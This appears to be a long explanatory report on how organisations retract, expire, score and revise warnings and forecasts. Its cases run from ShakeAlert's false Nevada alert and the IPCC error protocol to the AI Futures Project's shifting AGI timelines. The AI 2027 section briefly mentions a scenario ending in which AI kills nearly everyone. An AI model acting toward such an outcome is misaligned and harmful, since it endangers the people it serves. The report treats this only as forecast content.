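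According to an automatic summary by ShakeAlert (2025), the system sent its first message at 8:07:09. The summary, created five minutes later, contained a strong hint of the mistake. The system had used readings from five stations, but no station within 100 kilometres of the supposed epicentre had reported anything. A real earthquake of that size should have shown up most strongly at the nearest instruments.

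USGS had deleted its report of the earthquake by 8:20, according to KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025). In a notice on X, reproduced by 2 News Nevada (2025), USGS cancelled the alerts, said there had been no magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, and promised more information about the cause.

The plain statement that no earthquake had happened improved on the follow-up to an earlier false ShakeAlert in Ridgecrest, California. Insurance Journal's *California Earthquake False Alarm Offers a Lesson for Crisis Communicators* (2023) quotes that message: "USGS ShakeAlert message cancelled. Investigating. If you protected yourself, well done." Residents could not tell whether "cancelled" meant that there was no danger. Researchers interviewed 40 people there, and University at Albany's *CEHC Professor Examines Earthquake Post-Alert Messaging Following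 False Alarm* reports that many sheltered for a long time and were still confused after reading the follow-up. The town had recently been through real earthquakes, which probably made people slower to believe that they were safe. *Developing post-alert messaging* provides a decision tree and message templates for such cases, because scientists and emergency managers feared that false alerts would damage trust in a new system. Experiments are needed to test whether better wording protects that trust.

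USGS took much longer to explain the error than to withdraw the alert. On the day of the alert, ShakeAlert's operations lead, Robert de Groot, told KQED that something in the field had triggered the system (*False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*). Officials said that at least four stations had detected ground motion. Six days later, five members of Congress sent a letter, *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry* (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025), asking why several stations would report shaking when there was none and what safeguards existed.

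USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) appeared on 13 January, 40 days after the alert. Three of the five stations had produced false readings because communications between Reno and the data centres were malfunctioning. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. The first explanation was mostly wrong, since at least four of the five stations had not recorded real shaking. The cancellation notice did not need correcting because it had not stated a cause.

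USGS acknowledged that its software's safeguards against such signals had failed. According to a news report held by the AI Incident Database, it temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from the system. That made a repeat less likely, but presumably also made the system worse at detecting real earthquakes nearby. A permanent repair involves a similar trade-off, because extra checks take time and an alert is useful only if it arrives before the shaking. In its January account, USGS promised to change how the software recognises false triggers, but it called its analysis preliminary and gave no date for finishing the work.

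The system's record is still very good compared with that of tornado warnings. The team behind MyShake, an app that delivers the alerts, said it had sent more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and de Groot said this was the first alert sent without an earthquake. That is one false alarm in about 171 alerts, or roughly 0.6%, compared with more than 70% for US tornado warnings. The ratio makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because de Groot also mentioned real earthquakes for which it had alerted too many people, and the Ridgecrest message counts as a false alarm for those who received it.

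The system has also failed for reasons unrelated to detection. In October 2023, a time zone mistake sent out a scheduled drill at 3:19 a.m. instead of 10:19 a.m., according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). The article is mainly about a night in March 2026 when USGS's automated detection produced several more false earthquakes in California, of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8. This time the errors appeared only on a website and no phones sounded, because MyShake alerts people only at magnitude 4.5 or above.

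### Letting a warning expire

Officials can also set a warning's end date when they issue it. On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off south-western Japan, at the western edge of the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench that has produced some of the country's worst earthquakes. Within hours the Japan Meteorological Agency, acting on an expert panel's assessment, issued a "megaquake advisory", the first since the system began in 2017. The government asked people in the region to take special care for a week.

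At the news conference, the seismologist Naoshi Hirata put the chance of a larger earthquake in the next week or so at about one in several hundred, according to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*. He also gave a 70 to 80% chance of a magnitude 8 or 9 earthquake in the trough within 30 years. If that long-term risk were the same every week, it would be about one in 1,000 to one in 1,300 per week. By these estimates, the risk during the advisory was a few times higher than normal, but the chance that no larger earthquake would follow was still above 99%.

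Japan's week-long Nankai Trough megaquake advisory ended as planned in August 2024. Reuters' *Japan ends megaquake advisory on Nankai Trough disasters* (2024) reports that the disaster management minister, Yoshifumi Matsumura, told people they could return to normal life because monitoring had found nothing abnormal in the trough. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Governor's Comments on Lifting the Special Caution Regarding “Nankai Trough Megaquake Advisory”* (2024) gives the time as 17:00 on 15 August and adds another reason, that the chance of a further earthquake falls as time passes. The minister also asked people to keep checking their preparations and to be ready for a megaquake.

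Officials had nothing to retract, because they had said the risk was higher for a limited time, and that time was over. Setting the time limit beforehand also spared them a hard decision under pressure, since whoever lifts an open-ended warning will be blamed if the earthquake comes the next day. But people could easily mistake the end of the special week for the end of the danger, so the minister had to tell them to relax and to stay prepared in the same announcement.

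The advisory caused losses for some tourism businesses during the summer holidays, according to Bernama. Shops limited purchases of bottled water, and Arab News reports that the agriculture ministry asked people not to hoard. Temblor's *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning* (2024) raises the question of whether issuing the advisory was wise, scientifically and for society.

An internet survey by Ohtani and Hayashi suggests that the advisory achieved little. Far more people knew of this type of advisory than in a survey a year earlier, but it had little effect on how well they were prepared, and 25% of respondents took no action. These results don't show whether the quiet week made people less likely to respond next time. Japan should expect a megaquake after only one in several hundred of these advisories, so the public's reaction to uneventful weeks matters more than the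 outcome of any single week.

### Scoring every warning

If a storm weakens before a tornado warning expires, the local US National Weather Service office can cancel the warning or reduce its area. The service scores every tornado warning afterwards.

The office that issued the warning also gathers most of the evidence. It collects reports from trained spotters, police and the public, and sends staff to inspect damage when a tornado seems likely to have caused it. It then enters each confirmed event in *Storm Data*, the official national record, which is usually published a few months later.

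Under this routine, an expired warning enters the statistics even if nobody remembers it. But the record depends on someone finding the tornado. A brief one that crosses empty land at night may leave no witnesses and little damage, and the office's correct warning will then count as a false alarm. An office also has a reason to search harder for damage when it has issued a warning, because confirming a tornado would turn a false alarm into a hit, whereas confirming one it had not warned about would add a miss.

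The national figures are useful mostly to forecasters and the officials who oversee them, because residents never officially hear which warnings were false. The agency publishes narrative reviews, called service assessments, of its performance in some major disasters. These explain individual decisions much better than a national percentage can, but they rarely examine ordinary false alarms because most reviews follow a disaster.

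### Reviewing a pandemic that was milder than feared

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a different complaint after the 2009 influenza pandemic, which did occur as it had warned but killed far fewer people than many had feared. A new H1N1 virus appeared in Mexico and the United States that spring, and on 11 June WHO moved to phase 6, the highest level of its pandemic scale. Governments ordered large amounts of vaccine, and several in Europe used only a small part of what they had bought. By the time WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths. Most of the dead were never tested, and epidemiologists later estimated the total at roughly 150,000 to 575,000.

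Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the threat. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe charged that the response had wasted public money and caused unjustified fear. The same month, the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts behind WHO's pandemic guidance. Others claimed that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic to make the declaration possible. A page on its website had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses, and staff removed that description shortly before WHO moved to phase 6.

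WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, had convened an outside committee that spring under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine. The committee examined the pandemic response as part of the first review of the international treaty on health emergencies, which was then due. It reported to WHO's member states in May 2011, about a year after it first met.

The committee rejected the most serious charge, finding no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. On the definition, it concluded that the formal phases had always depended on how far a virus had spread and had never required a given number of deaths. A mild pandemic could therefore reach phase 6 under the existing rules.

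It also found that WHO was itself responsible for some of the suspicion. WHO had no consistent, measurable way to describe severity, although governments and families needed to know that most. It had removed the phrase from its website without properly explaining why. It had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic ended, so outsiders could not check them for conflicts of interest. It had also stopped holding regular press conferences on the pandemic after declaring phase 6, when public interest was at its height.

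The charge of exaggeration was therefore only partly fair. Chan had described the pandemic as moderate when she declared phase 6, so WHO did not claim that it was catastrophic. But the phases measured only spread, so a mild virus and a deadly one could both reach the top level, and many people took "phase 6" as a statement about danger. The committee recommended simpler phases and a separate measure of severity.

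WHO's own head had requested the review and appointed the committee's members, so the finding that nobody had acted improperly was unlikely to satisfy people who distrusted the organisation. The committee's list of specific failures is better evidence of its independence than its formal status is.

### Correcting a published assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted its correction procedure after a mistake about glaciers. Its 2007 report stated that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. The claim rested on poor sources, which the IPCC did not acknowledge until January 2010. A careful author could have found the problem before publication, without waiting until 2035 to see whether the forecast came true.

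An independent review of the IPCC's methods followed. The chair proposed a draft protocol, IPCC (2010), that October, and member governments adopted the final version the following May. The protocol, set out in IPCC (2011) with amendments from 2013, distinguishes corrections from revisions. It covers only errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, and excludes later research, new interpretations and differences of opinion.

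For a suspected error in an ordinary chapter, the steps are as follows:

1. Anyone can report the error by email. IPCC's *Error Protocol* asks for the publication, chapter, page and line. The IPCC's secretariat logs the claim.
2. The secretariat forwards it to the scientists who currently chair the relevant working group, and tells the person who reported it what will happen next.
3. The chairs and the working group's other elected officers decide whether to act. They can close the case at this point only if they all agree that no action is needed.
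4. Otherwise they consult the chapter's lead authors. If the authors accept the error, support staff fix a misprint, while the authors draft an erratum for anything larger. If the correction needs other expertise, a team that includes at least two outsiders drafts it within two months.
5. If the authors deny the error, they explain why in writing. The chairs have two months to appoint a small review group, which has two months to reply. If that group finds an error and the authors still disagree, the head of the IPCC has two months to appoint an independent committee of at least three experts. The committee then has two months to propose what to do.
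6. If agreement is still impossible, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", signed by its head, which describes the claim and leaves the matter to a later assessment.

The authors therefore take part in the correction but cannot block it alone. The contested erratum is particularly useful because it informs readers of a serious dispute even when nobody can settle it. The main drawback is that the process is slow. The four time limits in the fifth step add up to eight months, and the protocol sets no deadline for several of the other decisions. An error that also affects the summary for policymakers takes even longer to correct, because the IPCC must first correct the chapter and then get approval from its member governments or a committee acting for them.

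The protocol is also less open about claims of error that reviewers reject. The IPCC tracks claims in an internal system, and if reviewers find no error, the rules only require it to tell the person who made the claim. Outsiders who read the errata therefore cannot work out what share of claims succeeded. An erratum also does not have to include a reason. According to IPCC (2024), a short factsheet on the procedure, a statement explaining the error "may also be posted".

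The same distinction between errors and updates would help readers of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of research on advanced AI written for governments by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI changes so quickly that most differences between one edition and the next will reflect new evidence. A reader who notices a changed figure can tell whether the old one was a mistake only if the publisher lists errors separately from updates. The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for this report, because its editions are about a year apart and a disputed error could remain uncorrected until the next one was almost ready. AI developers' notices about dangerous capabilities need an even faster procedure, since a company may replace the model within months.

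## Moving a forecast date or probability

A forecaster who publishes a probability or a date may change it many times before anyone knows the outcome. Each change can look reasonable even when the whole series shows that the forecaster handles evidence badly. Dates cause extra confusion because they can move even when nothing has happened.

### Why nobody should be able to predict the next revision

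Suppose that on Wednesday the river authority puts the chance of a flood by Friday night at 30%. It will read an upstream gauge on Thursday and thinks there is a 40% chance of a high reading. After a high reading it would raise its forecast to 60%, and after a low one it would cut it to 10%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, is

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%.

This equals Wednesday's forecast, and it has to. If the authority expected Thursday's forecast to average 40%, it would already have reason to think a flood more likely than 30%, and it should say 40% on Wednesday. The general rule is

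today's probability = expected value of tomorrow's probability.

A forecast can therefore change a great deal, but nobody with the same information should be able to predict which way it will move on average. If the authority's forecasts tend to rise again after each rise, as in 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, the authority is under-reacting and should have made the first increase larger. If its forecasts tend to fall after a rise, it is over-reacting.

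The size of the changes can also show whether a forecaster is overreacting. A reviewer can square each change, add up the squares until the outcome is clear, and average the totals over many forecasts. For a forecaster who follows the rule and starts at probability p, the average should be p(1 − p). (Each change averages zero, so the expected square of the probability grows by the expected square of the change. It rises from p² to p, because the final probability is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.) For forecasts that start at 30%, the average should be 0.21. The series 30%, 50%, 20%, 60%, 0% totals 0.65, and a forecaster whose totals are usually that high is reacting to noise.

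Neither check works on a single short series. If rises and falls are equally likely, four changes will all go the same way about one time in eight by chance. Forecasts of rare events are harder still to check, because a sound one mostly drifts downwards. If there is a 20% chance of an earthquake in the next ten days, with the same risk each day, the forecast for those ten days should fall to about 11% after five quiet days. Anyone who looks only at quiet periods will see a predictable decline. The full record also includes the few periods when an earthquake struck and the forecast jumped to 100%, which balance out the decline.

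### How waiting moves a date

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as a flood by Friday, but not to a median date, which normally moves later as time passes without the event.

Take a forecaster who gives a new technology a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2040. The median date is therefore the end of 2030. Then 2027 ends, the technology has not arrived, and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The 20% has gone, and the remaining 80% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance of arrival by 2030 is now

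(50% − 20%) / (100% − 20%) = 37.5%.

Half of the remaining 80% is 40%, so the new median is the date by which the original forecast gave a probability of 20% + 40% = 60%. If the probability between 2030 and 2040 is spread evenly, that date is in spring 2034.

| Date | Original chance of arrival by then | Chance after 2027 passes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 20% | 0% |
| End of 2030 | 50% | 37.5% |
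| Spring 2034 | 60% | 50% |
| End of 2040 | 80% | 75% |

The median has moved by more than three years, though the forecaster has not changed their mind. If they made the original forecast at the end of 2024, the median was six years away then, and three years later it is still slightly more than six years away. A consistent forecaster can therefore produce the pattern critics joke about, in which a technology is always the same number of years off.

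Waiting alone doesn't excuse every delay in a forecast date. The forecaster can work out the date that waiting alone should have produced and publish it beside the new one. If waiting alone would have moved the median to 2034 but the new median is 2037, the other three years came from new evidence, a corrected mistake or a change of method, and the forecaster should say which.

Uncertainty can also grow after a quiet year. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, whether another year of data should narrow its estimates. The group replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily increase if AI seemed further away, because the probability would then be spread over more years.

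### How people react when a forecast changes

Forecasters sometimes deliberately under-react to new evidence because they fear that changing a forecast will damage trust. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) gives an example from western Washington in October 2016. On a Wednesday, forecasters warned of historic, destructive winds that Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm was clearly becoming less likely, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. Saturday was merely windy, and critics accused them of gross exaggeration.

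Burgeno and Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested this fear in three experiments. Students played consultants who advised schools whether to close for snow. In each of 24 rounds, they saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts for Wednesday, gave their advice, and then learned how much snow had fallen. They were told to recommend closing if they expected at least six inches. They lost 2 points for advising a school to close, and 6 for advising it to stay open when six inches or more fell. Students with enough points left at the end won money.

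The researchers varied whether Tuesday's forecast matched Monday's and whether it matched the actual snowfall. In the main rounds, an inaccurate forecast was wrong by two inches and on the wrong side of the six-inch line. After each result, students rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale:

| Average trust | Experiment 1 (363 students) | Experiment 2 (162) | Experiment 3 (158) |
|---|---|---|---|
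| Forecast unchanged | 3.21 | 3.32 | 3.40 |
| Forecast changed | 3.07 | 3.12 | 3.05 |
| Forecast accurate | 3.35 | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Forecast inaccurate | 2.93 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| Changed but accurate | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Unchanged but inaccurate | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |

Changing the forecast lowered trust in all three experiments, and getting it wrong lowered trust more. The last two rows are the most relevant to a forecaster deciding whether to revise a forecast after getting better information. Students trusted the forecaster who changed to the right answer more than the one who kept the wrong one, although the gap in the third experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

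Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters should not sacrifice accuracy for consistency. But those two rows apply only when the update is right. In the third experiment, a forecast that changed from right to wrong scored 2.89 for trust, while one that stayed right scored 3.70. On those averages, a forecaster who cared only about trust should update only if the new forecast had at least about an 89% chance of being the right one of the two. That figure is very rough because it depends heavily on the small gap between 3.21 and 3.11. Still, it suggests that the case for prompt updates depends more on helping people decide well than on protecting trust.

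The students used the updates sensibly. In the first experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their estimates by 0.83 inches, compared with 0.11 for an extra inch in Monday's. After a change in the forecast, they also expected a slightly wider range of outcomes and were more cautious. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed schools 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it had not.

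People may also read too much into the direction of a change. Earlier studies that Burgeno and Joslyn cite found that when a forecast rises from four inches to six, people expect it to keep rising. A forecaster who follows the rule for unbiased revision has already included any such trend in the new forecast, and may need to say so.

Half the students in the first experiment also saw a probability, such as a 30% chance of six inches or more. It made no significant difference to trust, but this was a poor test because the stated probabilities ran from 30% to 60% while the snow reached six inches half the time at every level. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022), a dissertation that includes the three experiments, adds a fourth that used forecasts from real storms and reliable probabilities. In that experiment, changed forecasts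 raised trust, and Burgeno suggests that the changes may have alerted students to the uncertainty. The probabilities strengthened this effect, reduced the loss of trust after an inaccurate forecast and helped students make better decisions.

These findings may not carry over to forecasts about advanced AI. The students saw two forecasts a day apart and learned the result immediately. Someone who hears a new date for advanced AI every few months, but sees no result for years, can't check whether the changes are improvements.

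### What the AI 2027 forecasters predicted

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland. In the scenario, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and then speeds up its own development, becoming far more capable than people by the end of that year. In one of two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

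The group has forecast several milestones, and a date for one cannot be compared directly with a date for another:

- An **automated coder** is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It replaced a slightly more demanding milestone from 2025, the superhuman coder.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
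- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)**, as the group uses the term, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence** is much better than the best humans at all of them.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI over several years. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group started its first draft of AI 2027 in January 2024. It stayed there until February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published, when he moved it to 2028. He then moved it to the end of 2029 in August, to about 2030 in November, and to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's median was 2031 when AI 2027 was published and January 2035 nine months later.

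The passing of a year without AGI explains little of this change. If Kokotajlo had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, a year without it should have moved his median only to the date by which he had originally given it a 52.5% chance of arriving, probably a few months later. He gave other reasons, including an argument from Lifland and a colleague about the gap between doing well on tests and doing real work, and later his impression that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario.

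All four of his changes during that year moved the date later, which looks like under-reaction, but four changes are too few to establish it. Before 2023 his dates had mostly moved earlier, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022.

At least one of Lifland's changes combined a revision with a correction. In July 2025 he moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 because of mistakes in the group's model and "downlift", evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. He did not say how much of the two-year change came from each.

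### How the press compared the wrong figures

The group released a new model at the end of 2025, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had retreated from his earlier forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

He had moved his date, but some reports exaggerated the change. In its clarification, the AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared an old modal year with a newer figure of a different kind. The modal year, the single most likely year for an event, comes earlier than the median in a forecast like this one because a long tail of late dates makes the median later. The authors had thought 2027 was roughly the most likely year for AGI, even though their medians were later.

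Kokotajlo's median had moved back by about two and a half years since publication, to December 2030. Comparing that new median with the old mode of 2027 makes the delay look like about three and a half years. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland put their most likely year at about 2028 or 2029, so the mode had moved by only a year or two.

Some reports also mixed in a third kind of figure, the date the model on the group's website gave when every input was set to its median. That date can differ a lot from the median of the model's simulations, because combining several uncertain inputs with long tails produces late dates more often than the median inputs suggest. The group used Lifland's inputs by default and stated this in a note, but reporters attributed the result to Kokotajlo, who expected AGI years earlier than Lifland.

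The authors said that comparing modes with medians was wrong, but they accepted part of the blame. They called the comparison "tricky" because they had not reported their new mode or old medians "very prominently". They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

They could have prevented much of this confusion by publishing the same statistic for the same milestone and the same person each time, with the old figure beside the new one. The title was harder to fix. Lifland told AXRP that it had made people focus on the date more than the group expected, and that some were annoyed to learn 2027 was not the group's median. He also said moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. That is an understandable reason to keep the plot, but the group could still have chosen a title without a year or put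 their medians on the first page.

### Criticism of the model

Lifland credits Peter Johnson with pointing out problems in the original model's calculations, which a computational physicist later critiqued at much greater length.

The physicist's main target was one of the model's curves for the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Researchers measure the length by how long a skilled person takes. In this curve the horizon first doubles after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is therefore

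4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

In the model, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value, so it passes any threshold set for a superhuman coder, even a trillion years, before the end of 2029. When somebody reran the whole model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most common arrival date was still in 2026.

The group had reasons to expect an accelerating curve. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need few extra skills for a two-month one, and an AI that beats people at everything should eventually handle tasks of any length. The model also stopped using the curve once the horizon reached the required level. These arguments support some acceleration but don't establish a rate of 10% per doubling, and the original model included no uncertainty about that figure. Lifland added it in a later version. He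 told AXRP that he accepted some of the technical criticisms and had adjusted the model, but thought the critique too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

The AI Futures Project reports that Lifland's own median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030 when the model's was December 2028, because he suspected the model had faults he didn't know about. By August 2026, he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth than the model's date.

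### Shorter forecasts in 2026

The dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) appeared in April, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revised the forecasts again in August. Their medians for an automated coder were:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
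| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project attributed April's change mostly to faster progress in AI coding. New models had continued a rapid trend in time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and METR's updated method showed a faster trend than its old one. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Both also moved their median AGI dates about a year and a half earlier.

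Separately, Kokotajlo was impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. The change depends on his opinion of what the measurements mean, so readers should weigh it differently from the measurements themselves.

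METR also had to correct its measurements in March 2026, when it changed the modelling behind them and reduced the measured horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The models were no less capable than before, but forecasters who had relied on the old figures had an input to correct. If every horizon falls by 20% and the doubling time is four months, the forecast date moves back by only about five weeks. If the cut affects only the newest models, the trend also becomes slightly slower, and the date moves back by about three and a half months for a forecaster who fits two years of data and extrapolates ten more doublings.

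By August the group had become less willing to rely on time horizons, partly because people disagreed so much about whether the curve accelerates. It added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, so uplift minus one had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months at his estimate of five months each, which gives May 2028.

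The present uplift is very uncertain. One METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic staff gave an average of 4 in a survey. The same calculation gives spring 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2, and autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4.

The group was encouraged that its three methods, based on horizons, revenue and uplift, gave similar dates. But it conceded that its members might have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters would be.

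Before August, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. From August, it assumed that development would go as fast as technically possible. That assumption alone could make some dates earlier, so the August row of the table is not strictly comparable with the others.

### Grading the scenario

The group has also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each measurable quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A July note raised this estimate to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90%.

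The individual results varied. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress in the length of coding tasks was almost exactly on pace with a central version of the 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as the curve the group had originally published, which it had drawn incorrectly.

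The overall figure also depends on how the graders combine the results. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse guide. In August the group dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. That removed one of the clearest misses, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change in questions.

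The group converts a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's timeline by that pace. The scenario reaches an automated coder 1.75 years after the starting point in spring 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this takes 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years, until mid-2027. At 60%, it takes until early 2028. This assumes that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace even as the scenario accelerates, which is a strong assumption to base on little more than a year of data.

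Some predictions failed in ways that a measure of pace does not capture. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritises acquiring computing power in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project called that section "more of a miss" because nothing like it seemed to have happened. It also found that AI companies' security was weaker than predicted, although the scenario's six-month gap between Chinese and American models was close to one estimate of seven months.

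The group could grade its predictions because its published scenario made dated claims. The group also reported results that count against the scenario. Graders who did not write the predictions would still be more convincing, particularly in deciding which questions to keep.

### The revision of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given such a researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave AGI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028 and called for a pause or substantial slowdown in the most advanced AI development.

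The main reason was a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This measure had been one of the furthest behind the scenario in August, and the new estimate put it five months ahead.

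Even under the most aggressive version of the group's August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Such a surprise justifies a large revision if the new measurement is right. But METR was unsure of its estimate and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the figure were 1.3 and the same share were due to AI, the speed-up would be only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues also said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were unlikely to change their main conclusions. They could not determine why the August model had been wrong.

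In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that many of these revisions were overdue because AI companies had already been saying that progress was accelerating. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. If that estimate was credible, the group under-reacted to it and could have predicted some of November's change in September. But forecasters had reason to discount a company's claims about itself until outsiders had examined them.

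He also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, including the analysis of what might slow progress.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest, and that OpenAI's figures fell further behind between June and October. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear right answers. He uses little data from Anthropic because, he says, it has not published comparable detail. Naam and METR are therefore mostly looking at different companies and different quantities. Both could be partly right, because AI could speed up a company's research considerably while still failing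 at many long, messy tasks.

A forecaster who gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 should, if none has arrived by then, move their median to the date by which they originally gave it an 80% chance. If their forecast has a long tail, that could be many years later, even if they have learned nothing else. They could publish that date now, so that readers can later distinguish the effect of waiting from a change of mind.

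## How wording and explanation affect trust after an error

Forecasters can influence how people react to an error through the wording of the original forecast and the explanation they give afterwards. Researchers have tested both, mostly in online experiments with invented volcanoes, shares and inflation figures. Some researchers asked participants how much they trusted the forecaster, while others measured credibility more directly, by how far participants moved their own estimates towards the forecaster's.

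### "Unlikely" or "20%"

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested what happens when a forecaster calls an event unlikely and it then occurs. The 291 participants in their first experiment read that a volcano was erupting and that a volcanologist had estimated the chance of lava travelling 3.5 kilometres. Each saw one of four versions of the estimate: "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". They rated, from 1 to 5, how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how much they trusted the expert to give complete and unbiased information. They then learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres, and rated the expert again.

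Credibility, the average of the two ratings, fell in all four groups. It fell least for "20% likelihood" and most for "unlikely". "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" still lost significantly more credibility than the number alone. Participants also thought "20% likelihood" was the least wrong of the four forecasts and "unlikely" the most wrong. Wording explained about 8% of the variation in lost credibility and 22% of the variation in how correct participants thought the forecast had been.

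In a second experiment, 243 people read about a flood or a forest fire. This time some saw a range, "10–30% likelihood", and forecasters who gave it kept as much trust as those who gave the single figure. A third experiment with 246 people found no significant difference between that range, a narrower one of 15–25%, and 20%. An earlier study of terrorism forecasts, which Jenkins and colleagues cite, found that a range protected the forecaster better than a single percentage. So forecasters who are unsure of their probability can probably give a range without losing more trust if the unlikely event happens.

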